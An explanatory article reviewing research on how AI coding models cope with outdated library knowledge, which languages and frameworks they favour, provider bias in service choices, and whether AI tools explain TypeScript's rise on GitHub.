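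Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the cause is how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training. This fits the example of the 9,000 old calls, but they did not count the code for each version, and nobody outside the laboratories could do so for commercial models. Newer functions may also be more specialised, in which case fewer people would use them however long they had been available.

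### A language that changes every six weeks

Languages change as well as libraries, and a new version of Rust comes out about every six weeks. Liang and colleagues built an earlier benchmark from 588 changes, 380 of them in Rust's standard library and the rest in 15 popular packages. For each change, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a programming task that requires the new API without naming it, along with a solution and tests.

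Ten models received the relevant API information, and their average pass@1 varied widely with the type of change. It was 65.8% for newly available functions, 58.2% for changed signatures and only 38.0% for behavioural changes, where a function keeps its name and parameters but does something different.

They also gave five models tasks from two periods. The first came before all the models' cutoffs and the second after them.

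| Period of the API changes | Pass@1 without API information | Pass@1 with API information |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | 32.5% | 41.4% |

The tasks differ between the two periods, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. In a separate comparison of 50 evolving and 50 stable APIs, the ten models averaged 54.6% on the evolving APIs and 72.2% on the stable ones, even with API information for both.

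The information added about 15 points for older APIs and 9 for newer ones. Models seem to use a description better when they have already seen related code, as the earlier studies of retrieval for low-resource languages also suggested.

Retrieving documentation raised the score on changes after the cutoff from 34.9% to 48.4%. Liang and colleagues say this closed about 60% of the gap to models given the right information directly. But for those models they use scores on the whole benchmark, which includes older changes, so the true proportion is unclear.

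### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A model may still use an old API even when its prompt describes the new one. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this on 11 models with 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. All the models had finished training before then. Each model had to write a short example using the changed API, given either a description of the change alone or the description and the official documentation.

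| Measure | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that used the change at least partly | 74.6% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| Share of that code that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% | 73.9% |

In the last column, the models also reasoned step by step and reviewed their own code against the documentation. Most of the improvement in that column came from the review.

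Models did worst when an existing function changed only slightly, for example by gaining or losing a parameter. With documentation, 58% of the code for these changes ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions. The models had already learned many of the replacements for deprecated functions, since 27 of the 45 deprecated APIs dated from before December 2023.

One failure shows how strong a familiar pattern can be. Ashik and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to use `np.unique_values`, and it wrote:

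```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

It had turned the new function's name into the name of a variable and called the old function.

These figures reflect more than conflict, since nearly half of the code that used the new API but failed to run had errors unrelated to the change. The study also did not test unchanged APIs for comparison, and 10 of the 11 models were open models with at most 34 billion parameters. Larger models gained more from information in the prompt in the R and Racket tests, so today's strongest models would probably do better here too.

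### Do agents notice that their code is out of date?

An agent can run its code, read documentation and inspect the installed library. Cipollone and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem of outdated code, because an agent only looks something up when it notices a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call often still runs, so nothing prompts the agent to check. In their test, Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions and never used it. But the instructions told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged it from searching.

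Tests of real coding agents give the argument some support. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (2026) compares several ways of giving an agent documentation for new features of Next.js, Vercel's web framework. A skill is a package of instructions and documents that an agent can open when it needs them, while AGENTS.md is a file that the agent always receives.

| Documentation | Tasks passed |
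|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Optional skill | 53% |
| Optional skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent ignored the optional skill in 56% of cases, as Cipollone and colleagues would predict. It passed every test when the index was always in view, so its problem was in deciding to look, not in using what it found. Vercel does not give the number of tasks, but the percentages fit a set of only 19.

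Google had better results with an optional skill. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, tested Gemini models on 117 requests for code that uses Google's Gemini service. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old software kits. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28% without help. With a skill and a tool for fetching documentation, it passed 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Older Gemini models improved much less. The test checked only which kit the model chose, so a program could pass without working.

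An agent's tools can also affect whether it gets current information. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that required an outside package and checked whether the agents chose the latest version. The table shows how often they did not.

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
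| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |

The agents did well in Python and JavaScript because the usual installation commands fetch the latest version by default. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a tool that had reached version 7. In Maven, Opus looked up the current version in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. An older version can be a sensible choice, and the agents sometimes picked one deliberately for compatibility.

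The argument is strongest for changes that cause no error. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after updates to Python, the JavaScript system Node.js or the database SQLite. In one case, Python's `sum()` had become more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals that a business had already stored. The team listed and tested every possible repair for each task. Checks with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

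Models also wrote complete repairs of their own. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the extra input cut the share accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model that wrote few wrong programs, the share fell only from 71% to 48%. An agent can therefore run its code, see no error and still be wrong about what an update changed.

### What developers and library authors can do

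Developers often pin a library to an exact version so that an update cannot break their program. An agent working on the program has to check which version is pinned. In a case from *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent had to repair a project pinned to an old version of the web framework Django. The project's own files listed the correct version, but the agent assumed a newer one, searched the web for advice that matched that assumption, and broke the project. Even when the version is specified, models often write code that does not fit it. Ashik and colleagues cite the benchmark GitChameleon 2.0, where the best models succeeded on 48% to 51% of tasks that specified a library version.

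For new projects, a program can check package versions automatically. When an agent tries to add a package, YUL compares the version with the official registry and blocks it if it is out of date. In runs where the agent had first chosen an old version, it ended up with the latest one 93% of the time with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. The latest version is safer because it includes recent security fixes, but LibEvoBench suggests that models perform worst on its newest features. A developer who enforces the latest version should therefore also give the agent the documentation for that version.

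Library authors have started to supply that documentation. Next.js now includes its documentation in the package, so the agent's copy matches the installed version. Its development server also automatically adds a notice to AGENTS.md, warning that APIs may differ from the agent's training data. Automating this matters because instructions can become outdated too. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed an instruction even when it conflicted with the code. Schmid and McDonald have the same concern about Google's skill, which users must update by hand.

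Compilers help when a change makes old code invalid. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) describes a Java library that began to require an extra argument. The compiler reported every call without it, and an agent used the errors to write a migration rule, a small program that added the argument throughout the project. The agent can still write a faulty rule, so developers need to compile and test the result. Compilers cannot detect behavioural changes, for which the more thoroughly evaluated remedy is an extra test based on the release note.

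Deprecation warnings fall between the two, because the old call still runs but prints a message. Neither LibEvoBench nor RustEvo² let models react to these messages, so their results give little evidence of how much warnings help an agent.

Model developers can also try to remove outdated knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, to stop writing deprecated calls from eight Python libraries. The best of eight methods, gradient difference, trains the model to avoid deprecated calls while continuing to train it on code it should keep, and it did relatively little damage to the model's other coding abilities. Calls deprecated after the model's cutoff were much harder to remove, probably because nearly all the code in the corpus still used them.

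## Which languages, libraries and frameworks models choose and handle best

Popular languages and libraries appear more often in training data than their rivals, which can affect the code that models write in two ways. When a user doesn't name a language or library, the model may favor a popular one. When the user does name one, the model may handle a popular tool better than an obscure one. The two effects need separate evidence, because a model could pick Python for nearly everything and still write good Go on request.

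### What models write when the user names no language

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Coder. They took problems from six benchmarks, removed any that mentioned a programming language, and asked for three answers to each. Every model used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems.

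Four of the six benchmarks are based on Python problems, and their wording may hint at Python. On AixBench, whose reference solutions are in Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 53.5% of the problems and Python for 38.8%. Models therefore seem to respond to cues in a problem's description even when it names no language.

The second test used five projects for which Python is a less natural choice: a web server for many simultaneous users, a graphical interface, a fast trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a system-level application. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Programmers often use C, C++ or Rust for such work because programs in these languages run faster and control memory more closely. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in eight. No model ever wrote Rust. For the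 trading platform, five of the eight models wrote Python all 100 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Java in 63% of its answers, C++ in 30% and Python in 7%.

The study's widely repeated figure of 58% comes from the 23 combinations, so it is not the share of programs written in Python. A request for "initial code" may also lead models to write a prototype, for which Python is a reasonable choice even if the finished product would need a faster language.

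The models' own advice was different. When Twist and colleagues asked them to list the best languages for each project in order, the first recommendation matched the language the model actually used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. The team also compared the full rankings with Kendall's τ, which for a list without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose a model recommends C++, Rust, Java and Python, in that order, but writes Python most often, then Java, C++ and Rust. Only one of the six pairs agrees, so τ is −0.67. The team found no significant correlation for languages, but many models used a single language in all 100 attempts, which leaves hardly any ranking to compare. The seven matches out of 40 are better evidence. For libraries, nine of 40 correlations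 were significant, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. A user who wants the language that a model recommends should name it in the request for code.

### Why Python?

Twist and colleagues argue that the mix of languages on GitHub cannot explain models' preference for Python. Python did not have the most contributors there until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should lead to more varied choices. They suspect that model developers favour Python when building the corpus or in post-training. StarCoder2's training data supports the first part of the argument, since it contained about as much Java and JavaScript as Python.

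Part of the preference could come from how models pick tokens. Most have a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each option to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 makes the most likely choice even more likely. If a model gives Python, JavaScript and Java probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 raises Python to 61%. The open models in the study ran at 0.6 or 0.7. The commercial models ran at 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and wrote almost as much Python, so temperature explains at most a small part of the preference for Python.

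A more likely explanation is that GitHub's overall mix is the wrong comparison. The model has to predict which language follows a short request in English. Examples of this are rare in whole repositories but common in tutorials, forum answers and exercises, where Python probably makes up a far larger share. No study in this literature has measured the mix of languages in such material.

Python's wide use in AI work may add to the effect. AI researchers wrote HumanEval, MBPP and many later benchmarks in Python, so a developer who wants good scores has a reason to post-train on similar tasks. Twist and colleagues did not test this directly by giving the same open requests to a base model and its post-trained version.

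Post-training could set other defaults in the same way. *WebCoder* (2026) describes a method for training models to build websites, and its task prompt requires React (a JavaScript library for user interfaces), TypeScript and the build tool Vite. The prompt in *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of whole web applications, also requires React with Vite and forbids other frameworks unless the specification asks for one. A model trained on thousands of such tasks would probably write React by default. However, both are research projects, and the large laboratories do not disclose their prompts.

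### How narrow the choice of libraries is

Twist and colleagues gave models 525 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and told them to use at least one outside library. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, close to the 34 used in the benchmark's reference solutions to these tasks. The team contrasts the models' count with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that have over 100,000 downloads, but the count alone does not show that models choose more narrowly than people.

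The models' choice of particular libraries is better evidence. Models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. The instruction to use an outside library may have encouraged this, although looser instructions gave similar results. The team also compared established libraries with rivals that were gaining GitHub stars faster.

| Purpose | Established library | Use | Faster-growing rival | Use |
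|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

Stars measure interest rather than quality, and an established library is often the safer choice because it has more documentation and a model is more likely to use it correctly. But a user who knows only what the model suggests may never hear of the alternative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two newest models in the study, used FastAPI for 48% of its web servers and Flask for 39%, so the preference for older libraries was already weakening in some models.

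### What coding agents pick

In an existing project, the owners have usually made these choices already. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents, and only 1.3% added a new library. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, which the paper contrasts with the narrow choices in the earlier study, but this variety mostly reflects differences among the 1,832 projects. Even so, a few libraries dominate. React appears in 36% of the TypeScript and JavaScript changes that import an outside library, and the testing tool pytest appears in 42% of the Python ones.

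Coding agents have more choice of tools when they start a project or add a feature. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "add feature flags". Their company, Amplifying, repeated the test with newer models and published the results in July 2026 as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Claude Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions all 55 times it picked a tool for automated jobs, and Stripe all 21 times it picked one for payments. For databases in Next.js projects, it chose Drizzle 13 times and the older Prisma once.

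Models therefore still concentrate on a few favourites in 2026, but these are not always the oldest tools. Models also write more of the code themselves. The share of requests they met without an outside product rose from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. For caching (storing results for reuse), it rose from zero to 57%, although every cache Fable wrote came with a note naming Redis, an established product, as the later replacement. The most common pick also differed between starter projects in 13 of 20 categories.

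Amplifying tested only Claude models in this comparison and has few picks in some categories. It also sells similar benchmarks to software vendors. The language of each starter project was already set, so the test does not show whether Fable 5 would write a trading platform in Python. None of these later studies lets current models choose the language freely.

A model's developer can also affect its choices. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models 20 Python tasks that need an outside service, such as storage or translation, for which several companies offer comparable products. To account for general popularity, they measured bias as the rate at which a company's own model chose its services minus the rate at which three unaffiliated models (from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did. If Google's model picked Google 60% of the time and the unaffiliated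 models did so 40% of the time, the bias would be 20 percentage points.

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a significant bias towards their developer's services, or those of a close partner, when answering a single request. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. When the models worked as agents and built a ten-file repository, that bias grew to 39.2 points. If Gemini's first file used a Google service, 90.3% of its choices in four later files with unrelated purposes were also Google services.

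Knowing all ten files in advance could explain part of the increase. To check this, Catal and colleagues had Gemini write the whole repository in a single answer, and its use of Google services fell from 79.0% to 43.2%. The agent's way of working therefore strengthens the bias, which complicates the suggestion in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) that such preferences follow the model rather than the tool around it. The cause of the bias is unknown. It may arise because a company trains its model on more of its own documentation, but Catal and colleagues did not test any explanation and warn against inferring intent from the results.

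Sometimes a product's designers choose the language or framework before the model writes any code. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) describes services that build complete applications from short requests. In May 2026, Lovable started its projects from a fixed TypeScript template, and v0 produced Next.js applications.

### Pass rates in nine languages

The second effect concerns tools that the user has named. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a sociological term for advantages that build on themselves. It tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website that sets programming exercises and tests the answers. Each model wrote one solution to each problem in each of nine languages, for a total of 135,495 attempts. The table gives pass@1 in percent for three of the models.

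| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.6 | 45.5 |
| C++ | 78.8 | 68.6 | 41.7 |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| JavaScript | 75.7 | 64.5 | 45.6 |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.0 |
| C | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

Models score much lower in Erlang and Racket than in the other seven languages. Among those seven, popularity doesn't predict scores well. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go than in JavaScript or C, although both rank above Go in the TIOBE index of language popularity.

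For DeepSeek-V3, Gu and colleagues report a gap of 44.8 points between five popular languages and a group of Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket. But their own pass rates give a gap of 28 points, which shrinks to about two without Erlang and Racket. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 15 points lower in Go and Rust than in the popular languages. Gu and colleagues also conclude that a language's popularity predicts success better than the model's strength. That holds for Erlang and Racket, but in Rust, switching from GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek-V3 raised the score by 47 points, while switching DeepSeek-V3 from Rust to Python raised it by only nine.

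The gap between languages was wider on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but 59% of the hard ones in Python and 5% in Erlang.

Compile errors caused most failures in Erlang and Racket, which the team takes as a sign that models had not learned the basic syntax. LeetCode reports a faulty Python program as a runtime error instead, so the two kinds of error have to be added together to compare the languages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined total was 726 programs in Python, 757 in C++ and 778 in Java, compared with 2,384 in Racket and 2,969 in Erlang, which supports the team's explanation. However, about a quarter of the programs failed in this way in each of Python, C++ and Java, which is odd because the model knows these languages well. An unclear prompt or a fault in extracting the code may have lowered all the scores.

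Memorised answers may have raised the scores in popular languages. People have published solutions to LeetCode problems for years, presumably far more often in Python or Java than in Erlang. Gu and colleagues say they chose new problems from 2025 to limit this, but their 3,011 problems, drawn from the site's free ones, must be mostly older. They also treat overlap with the training data as a sign of a language's popularity, which it can be, but it also means that part of the gap in scores comes from recall rather than skill at new problems.

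Benchmarks of real projects don't rank languages consistently either. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found Java the easiest language for agents and Rust the hardest, and suggests the amount of training data as a possible reason. In *LoLBench*, agents did well in Rust but passed only 6.0% of the target tests in Java.

### Pass rates by framework

A framework is a library that provides the overall structure of an application. Gu and colleagues had agents build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue and a booking system for meeting rooms, with each of six framework combinations. The agents were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the agent until the application worked or the agent ran out of attempts.

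Models solved most of the tasks, often within one to three attempts, when they used Vue with the Java framework Spring Boot, React with Express, or Django. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and the Rust framework Actix Web, they often needed more than five attempts or never succeeded. FastAPI has more GitHub stars than Django or Spring Boot by the paper's count, so the problem with Svelte and FastAPI may have been Svelte, the combination, or the smaller number of complete example applications that use both.

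The team also tested eight more specialised systems, such as a chat server, each in three versions labelled A, B and C. They report that agents needed one or two rounds of correction for mainstream tools (A) and five to ten for niche ones (C). The published prompts do not match these labels. For a high-traffic gateway, version A is Rust with Axum and version C is Python with FastAPI, and for the chat server version A is Elixir. The prompts also specify which tools to use, so the experiment cannot support the paper's claim that models favoured Python and JavaScript where Go or Rust would suit better.

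Tests from 2026 suggest that a framework's design matters as much as its popularity. *WebCompass* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models built and edited web pages best in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and usually did worst in Vue. The paper attributes this to Vue files mixing three kinds of syntax. Plain pages also need no build tools, which removes one source of failure. Plain code had a smaller advantage when the models repaired faults, and GPT-5.2 did best at this in React. In *MulFCoder* (2026), an agent system fixed compilation failures more often in React and Vue than in Angular, another established framework. Many React and Vue errors were local, while Angular errors more often came from how parts of a project fit together.

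Prescribing a framework may handicap models less than it used to. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents build web applications from designs, sometimes with a free choice of tools and sometimes with a set framework, such as Astro, Next.js or SvelteKit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the set framework in 88.3% of runs. In the rest, all by GPT-5.5, the researchers detected React where they had asked for Next.js. Some of these may be detection errors, because Next.js is built on React. Prescribing a framework changed the average score by no more than 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the margin of error. All the frameworks named in the paper have large communities, so the result is only weak evidence about obscure ones.

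### AI's own effect and older advantages

Gu and colleagues describe a loop in which popular tools get better AI support, developers therefore choose them, and the code those developers publish trains the next models. Their experiments cover only the first step. They also say they cannot separate what AI adds from advantages popular tools already had, such as clearer error messages, fuller documentation, fewer bugs and more ready-made components. These advantages help human programmers too, so an application in SolidJS and Actix Web might take a person longer to write than one in Django even without AI.

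To separate the advantage popular frameworks already had from any that AI adds, researchers could have people and agents build the same applications in the same frameworks. If people need 10 hours with the popular framework and 15 with the niche one, the older advantage is a factor of 1.5. If agents need two attempts with the popular framework and six with the niche one, their gap is a factor of three, and AI has doubled the niche framework's disadvantage. If both gaps are the same size, AI leaves the old balance unchanged. Gu and colleagues had no human comparison, so their results fit either case. Finding out whether developers follow the models' choices would also require data on what developers use.

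## TypeScript on GitHub: whether AI tools change what developers use

According to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), TypeScript became the most used language on the site in August 2025, overtaking Python and JavaScript for the first time. TypeScript, designed at Microsoft, extends JavaScript by letting programmers declare what kind of data each variable and function handles. Its compiler checks the code against those declarations and then produces ordinary JavaScript, which web browsers can run.

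GitHub ranks languages by how many people contribute code in each one during a month. One person can count towards several languages. The totals below are calculated from the gains and growth rates that GitHub reports.

| Language | Contributors, August 2024 | Contributors, August 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.64 million | 66.6% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 48.8% |
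| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 24.8% |
| Java | 0.84 million | 1.02 million | 20.7% |
| C# | 0.62 million | 0.75 million | 22.2% |

TypeScript had been third a year earlier, and its lead over Python was only about 42,000 contributors, or 1.6%. In the year to August 2025, developers created more repositories in JavaScript (9.35 million) and Python (9.26 million) than in TypeScript (5.39 million), although TypeScript grew fastest by this measure too. The language figures cover only public activity, and 81.5% of contributions on GitHub went to private repositories.

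### The convenience loop

GitHub attributes TypeScript's rise to web frameworks that start new projects in TypeScript and to AI tools that work better with strict types. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths, who promotes GitHub's tools to developers, expands on the second reason by describing a "convenience loop". When an AI assistant makes a technology easy to use, developers remember that and choose it again. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* adds a last step, in which this repeated use produces more training data. With that step, the loop is the same one that Gu and colleagues describe.

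GitHub has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells Copilot, and Griffiths's article recommends a dashboard for tracking Copilot use. GitHub is also a subsidiary of Microsoft (heise online, *GitHub*, 2025), which develops TypeScript. These interests don't cast doubt on the contributor counts, but the explanation needs separate evidence.

The loop starts from the claim that models write popular languages better. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit, head of the team behind Copilot, imagines a model that has seen a trillion examples of TypeScript and only thousands of Haskell. But in tests by Giagnorio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini did nearly as well in Haskell as in Python. The gap was very large only for languages such as Gleam, which few developers were considering as an alternative to TypeScript.

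JavaScript is a more serious problem for the feedback-loop explanation. Public corpora contain more JavaScript than TypeScript, and developers still create more new repositories in JavaScript. If a model's skill followed the amount of code, and developers followed the model's skill, JavaScript should have pulled further ahead. Because TypeScript extends JavaScript, a model can apply most of what it learned from one to the other, but that would only make it equally good at both, as Codex was in 2022.

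A little algebra shows what the loop can and cannot do. Suppose language A makes up a share *c* of existing code. A model chooses the language for a share *a* of new code and picks A at a rate *m*, while developers choose the rest in the old proportions. A's share of the new code is then

$$n = a\,m + (1-a)\,c,$$

which is larger than *c* only if *m* is larger than *c*. With *c* at 60% and the model choosing for half of the new code, a model that always picks A raises its share of new code to 80%. A model that picks A 60% of the time changes nothing. So the loop needs models that exaggerate the majority, as the ones that Twist and colleagues tested did with Python.

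When models exaggerate the majority in their training data, they strengthen whichever language is already ahead. That cannot explain how TypeScript overtook JavaScript, which had more code to begin with. GitHub suggests that TypeScript's types may be the reason.

### What a type checker adds

This TypeScript function should add a delivery fee to the price of an order:

```typescript
function addShipping(total: number, fee: string): number {
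  return total + fee;
}
```

The fee is a string because web forms usually deliver what a user types as text. In JavaScript, a plus sign between a number and a string joins them as text, so an order of 40 with a fee of 15 comes to "4015" and the program keeps running. The TypeScript compiler rejects the function because its first line declares a number as the result and its second line returns a string. A coding agent that runs the compiler gets an error pointing to that line and can convert the fee to a number. If the agent then wrote a minus sign by mistake, the compiler would accept it, since subtracting two numbers also gives a number.

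Types could guide the model while it writes. Griffiths argues that once a programmer declares a variable to be a string, the model can rule out every operation that doesn't work on strings. The evidence for this is weak, since Codex did almost as well when Cassano and colleagues removed the types from the problems they gave it.

The other way is to catch mistakes afterwards. The evidence usually cited for this is a 2025 finding, which InfoQ takes from Visual Studio Magazine, that 94% of the compile errors in code written by language models were type errors. The figure comes from work on type-constrained generation, in which software checks types while the model is writing and blocks any token that cannot lead to a correctly typed program.

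Suppose a model writes 100 TypeScript programs and 20 fail to compile. By this figure, about 19 of the 20 contain type errors and one has faulty syntax. Type checking is therefore worthwhile, since a checker that looked only at syntax would miss nearly all of these failures. But the figure is a share of compile errors, so it doesn't measure how many of the other 80 programs do the wrong thing. It also doesn't show that models make fewer mistakes in TypeScript than in JavaScript, because a model may make the same mistake in both languages and have it caught sooner in TypeScript.

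Catching type errors sooner matters most to an agent that can run the checker and try again, and agents were still fairly new in 2025. GitHub's own coding agent opened just over a million pull requests between May and September 2025, while developers merged about 43 million a month. Other companies' agents opened more, and programmers who used Copilot only for suggestions could still see type errors in their editors. Even so, agents fixing their own type errors can hardly explain a million new TypeScript contributors by August.

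Other languages with compulsory types grew less than JavaScript, which suggests that types were not drawing developers. The number of contributors grew by 21% in Java and 22% in C#, compared with 25% in JavaScript. The number of new repositories grew by 9% in Java, 11% in C# and 12% in C++, but by 15% in JavaScript and 53% in Python, which checks types only if a programmer adds them and runs a separate tool.

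InfoQ points to two smaller typed languages that grew faster than TypeScript. Luau, the language of the game platform Roblox, grew by 194%, and Typst, a language for typesetting documents, by 108%. Each had about 3,600 developers, so a modest number of newcomers produces a large percentage increase. Developers also seem more likely to learn Luau because Roblox is popular than because the language has types.

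GitHub also reports a 324% rise in AI-related projects written mainly in shell scripts, which have no such types and which few programmers enjoy writing. Gazit says developers can now hand the unpleasant parts to an agent. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument that AI explains TypeScript's growth. If AI leads developers to choose TypeScript because models write it reliably, and shell because they no longer have to write it themselves, then growth in almost any language would confirm the theory. The interview gives a different figure for shell, 206%, and applies it to "AI-generated projects", whereas Octoverse's figure is for projects tagged as being about AI, which people may have written by hand.

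### Frameworks, new accounts and AI projects

The simplest rival explanation, which GitHub lists first, is that nearly every major framework for building web pages now creates new projects in TypeScript by default. A developer who runs the usual set-up command becomes a TypeScript contributor with the first commit, without having compared the language with JavaScript. GitHub describes TypeScript's rise as the peak of a decade-long move towards typed JavaScript, which began well before AI assistants existed.

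AI tools can add to this effect without anyone judging how well models write TypeScript. Application builders such as Lovable use a fixed TypeScript template, so the user doesn't pick the language. If such services had similar defaults in 2025, some of the new contributors were using TypeScript because it was their tool's default. AI would still be affecting language use, but through product decisions at a few companies, which could change their templates whatever the training data contained.

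GitHub's own growth explains another part of TypeScript's increase. The site gained about 36 million accounts in the year, growing by roughly a quarter to 180 million. JavaScript, Java and C# grew at about that rate. If TypeScript had done the same, it would have had 1.98 million contributors instead of 2.64 million, which leaves about 660,000 for frameworks, types and AI tools to explain. The same calculation leaves about 410,000 for Python and almost none for JavaScript. This is only a rough guide, because most account holders do not contribute code in a given month, but it shows that JavaScript kept pace with the site.

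It is fairly clear that Python has grown partly because people are building AI software, which has little to do with how well models write Python. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that developers wrote nearly half of all new AI projects mainly in Python. Most machine learning libraries are for Python, and Gazit gives this as the reason to choose it.

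None of GitHub's evidence separates these causes. Octoverse describes its activity figures as "observational signals rather than causal claims", and refers to correlations between language use and the adoption of AI tools. Gazit's interview includes the claim that developers who use AI tools are more likely to adopt typed languages for new projects, but gives no figures. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because web developers may be keener on AI tools than, for example, people who maintain old banking systems, and would choose TypeScript anyway.

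Griffiths suggests that readers look at the last three technologies they chose and ask how much AI support mattered. If the answer is "not much", she would bet that it mattered more than they realised, so no answer a developer gives could count against the theory.

A better test would compare similar developers who gained access to an AI tool at different times, and count the languages of their next new projects. GitHub has the data for this. It has invited researchers to run staged experiments on its coding agent, but to study the agent's effects within repositories, not the choice of language. The study would need to exclude projects started from a template, or at least count them separately, because the template sets the language before the developer or the model can choose one.

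### Surveys and rankings in 2026

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people. JavaScript was the most used language at 62%, followed by SQL, HTML/CSS and Python at 58% each. The top ten languages were mostly the same as the year before, although 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents now use them daily.

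A survey like this is slow to show a move from JavaScript to TypeScript, because respondents can name several languages and someone who writes TypeScript probably uses JavaScript too. Still, it shows no sign that daily AI use is quickly changing the ranking of the leading languages. This may be partly because the most common use of AI in development, at 67%, was to generate code in areas the developer already knew. People who use a model mainly for familiar work have little reason to change languages because of it.

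Other rankings give no clearer support to typed languages. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) reports that Python ranked first that month in the TIOBE index, which relies on search engines. Go returned to the top ten and pushed out Rust, whose compiler is much stricter than TypeScript's. In the Stack Overflow survey a month earlier, Rust had risen to twelfth place. Two rankings from the same autumn can show a language moving in opposite directions, so a change of a few places in either is poor evidence for any theory about AI.

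Outsiders who want to extend GitHub's series face a break in the public data. According to *GitHub Language Trends*, an independent index, GitHub's public event log named one main language for each repository until September 2025, when GitHub removed that field. The index now divides a repository's activity among its languages in proportion to the amount of code in each. For a project with 80% TypeScript, 15% CSS and 5% shell script, 100 pull requests used to count as 100 for TypeScript and now count as 80. TypeScript's share can therefore drop between the two periods even if nobody changes what they write.

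### Agents' code in future corpora

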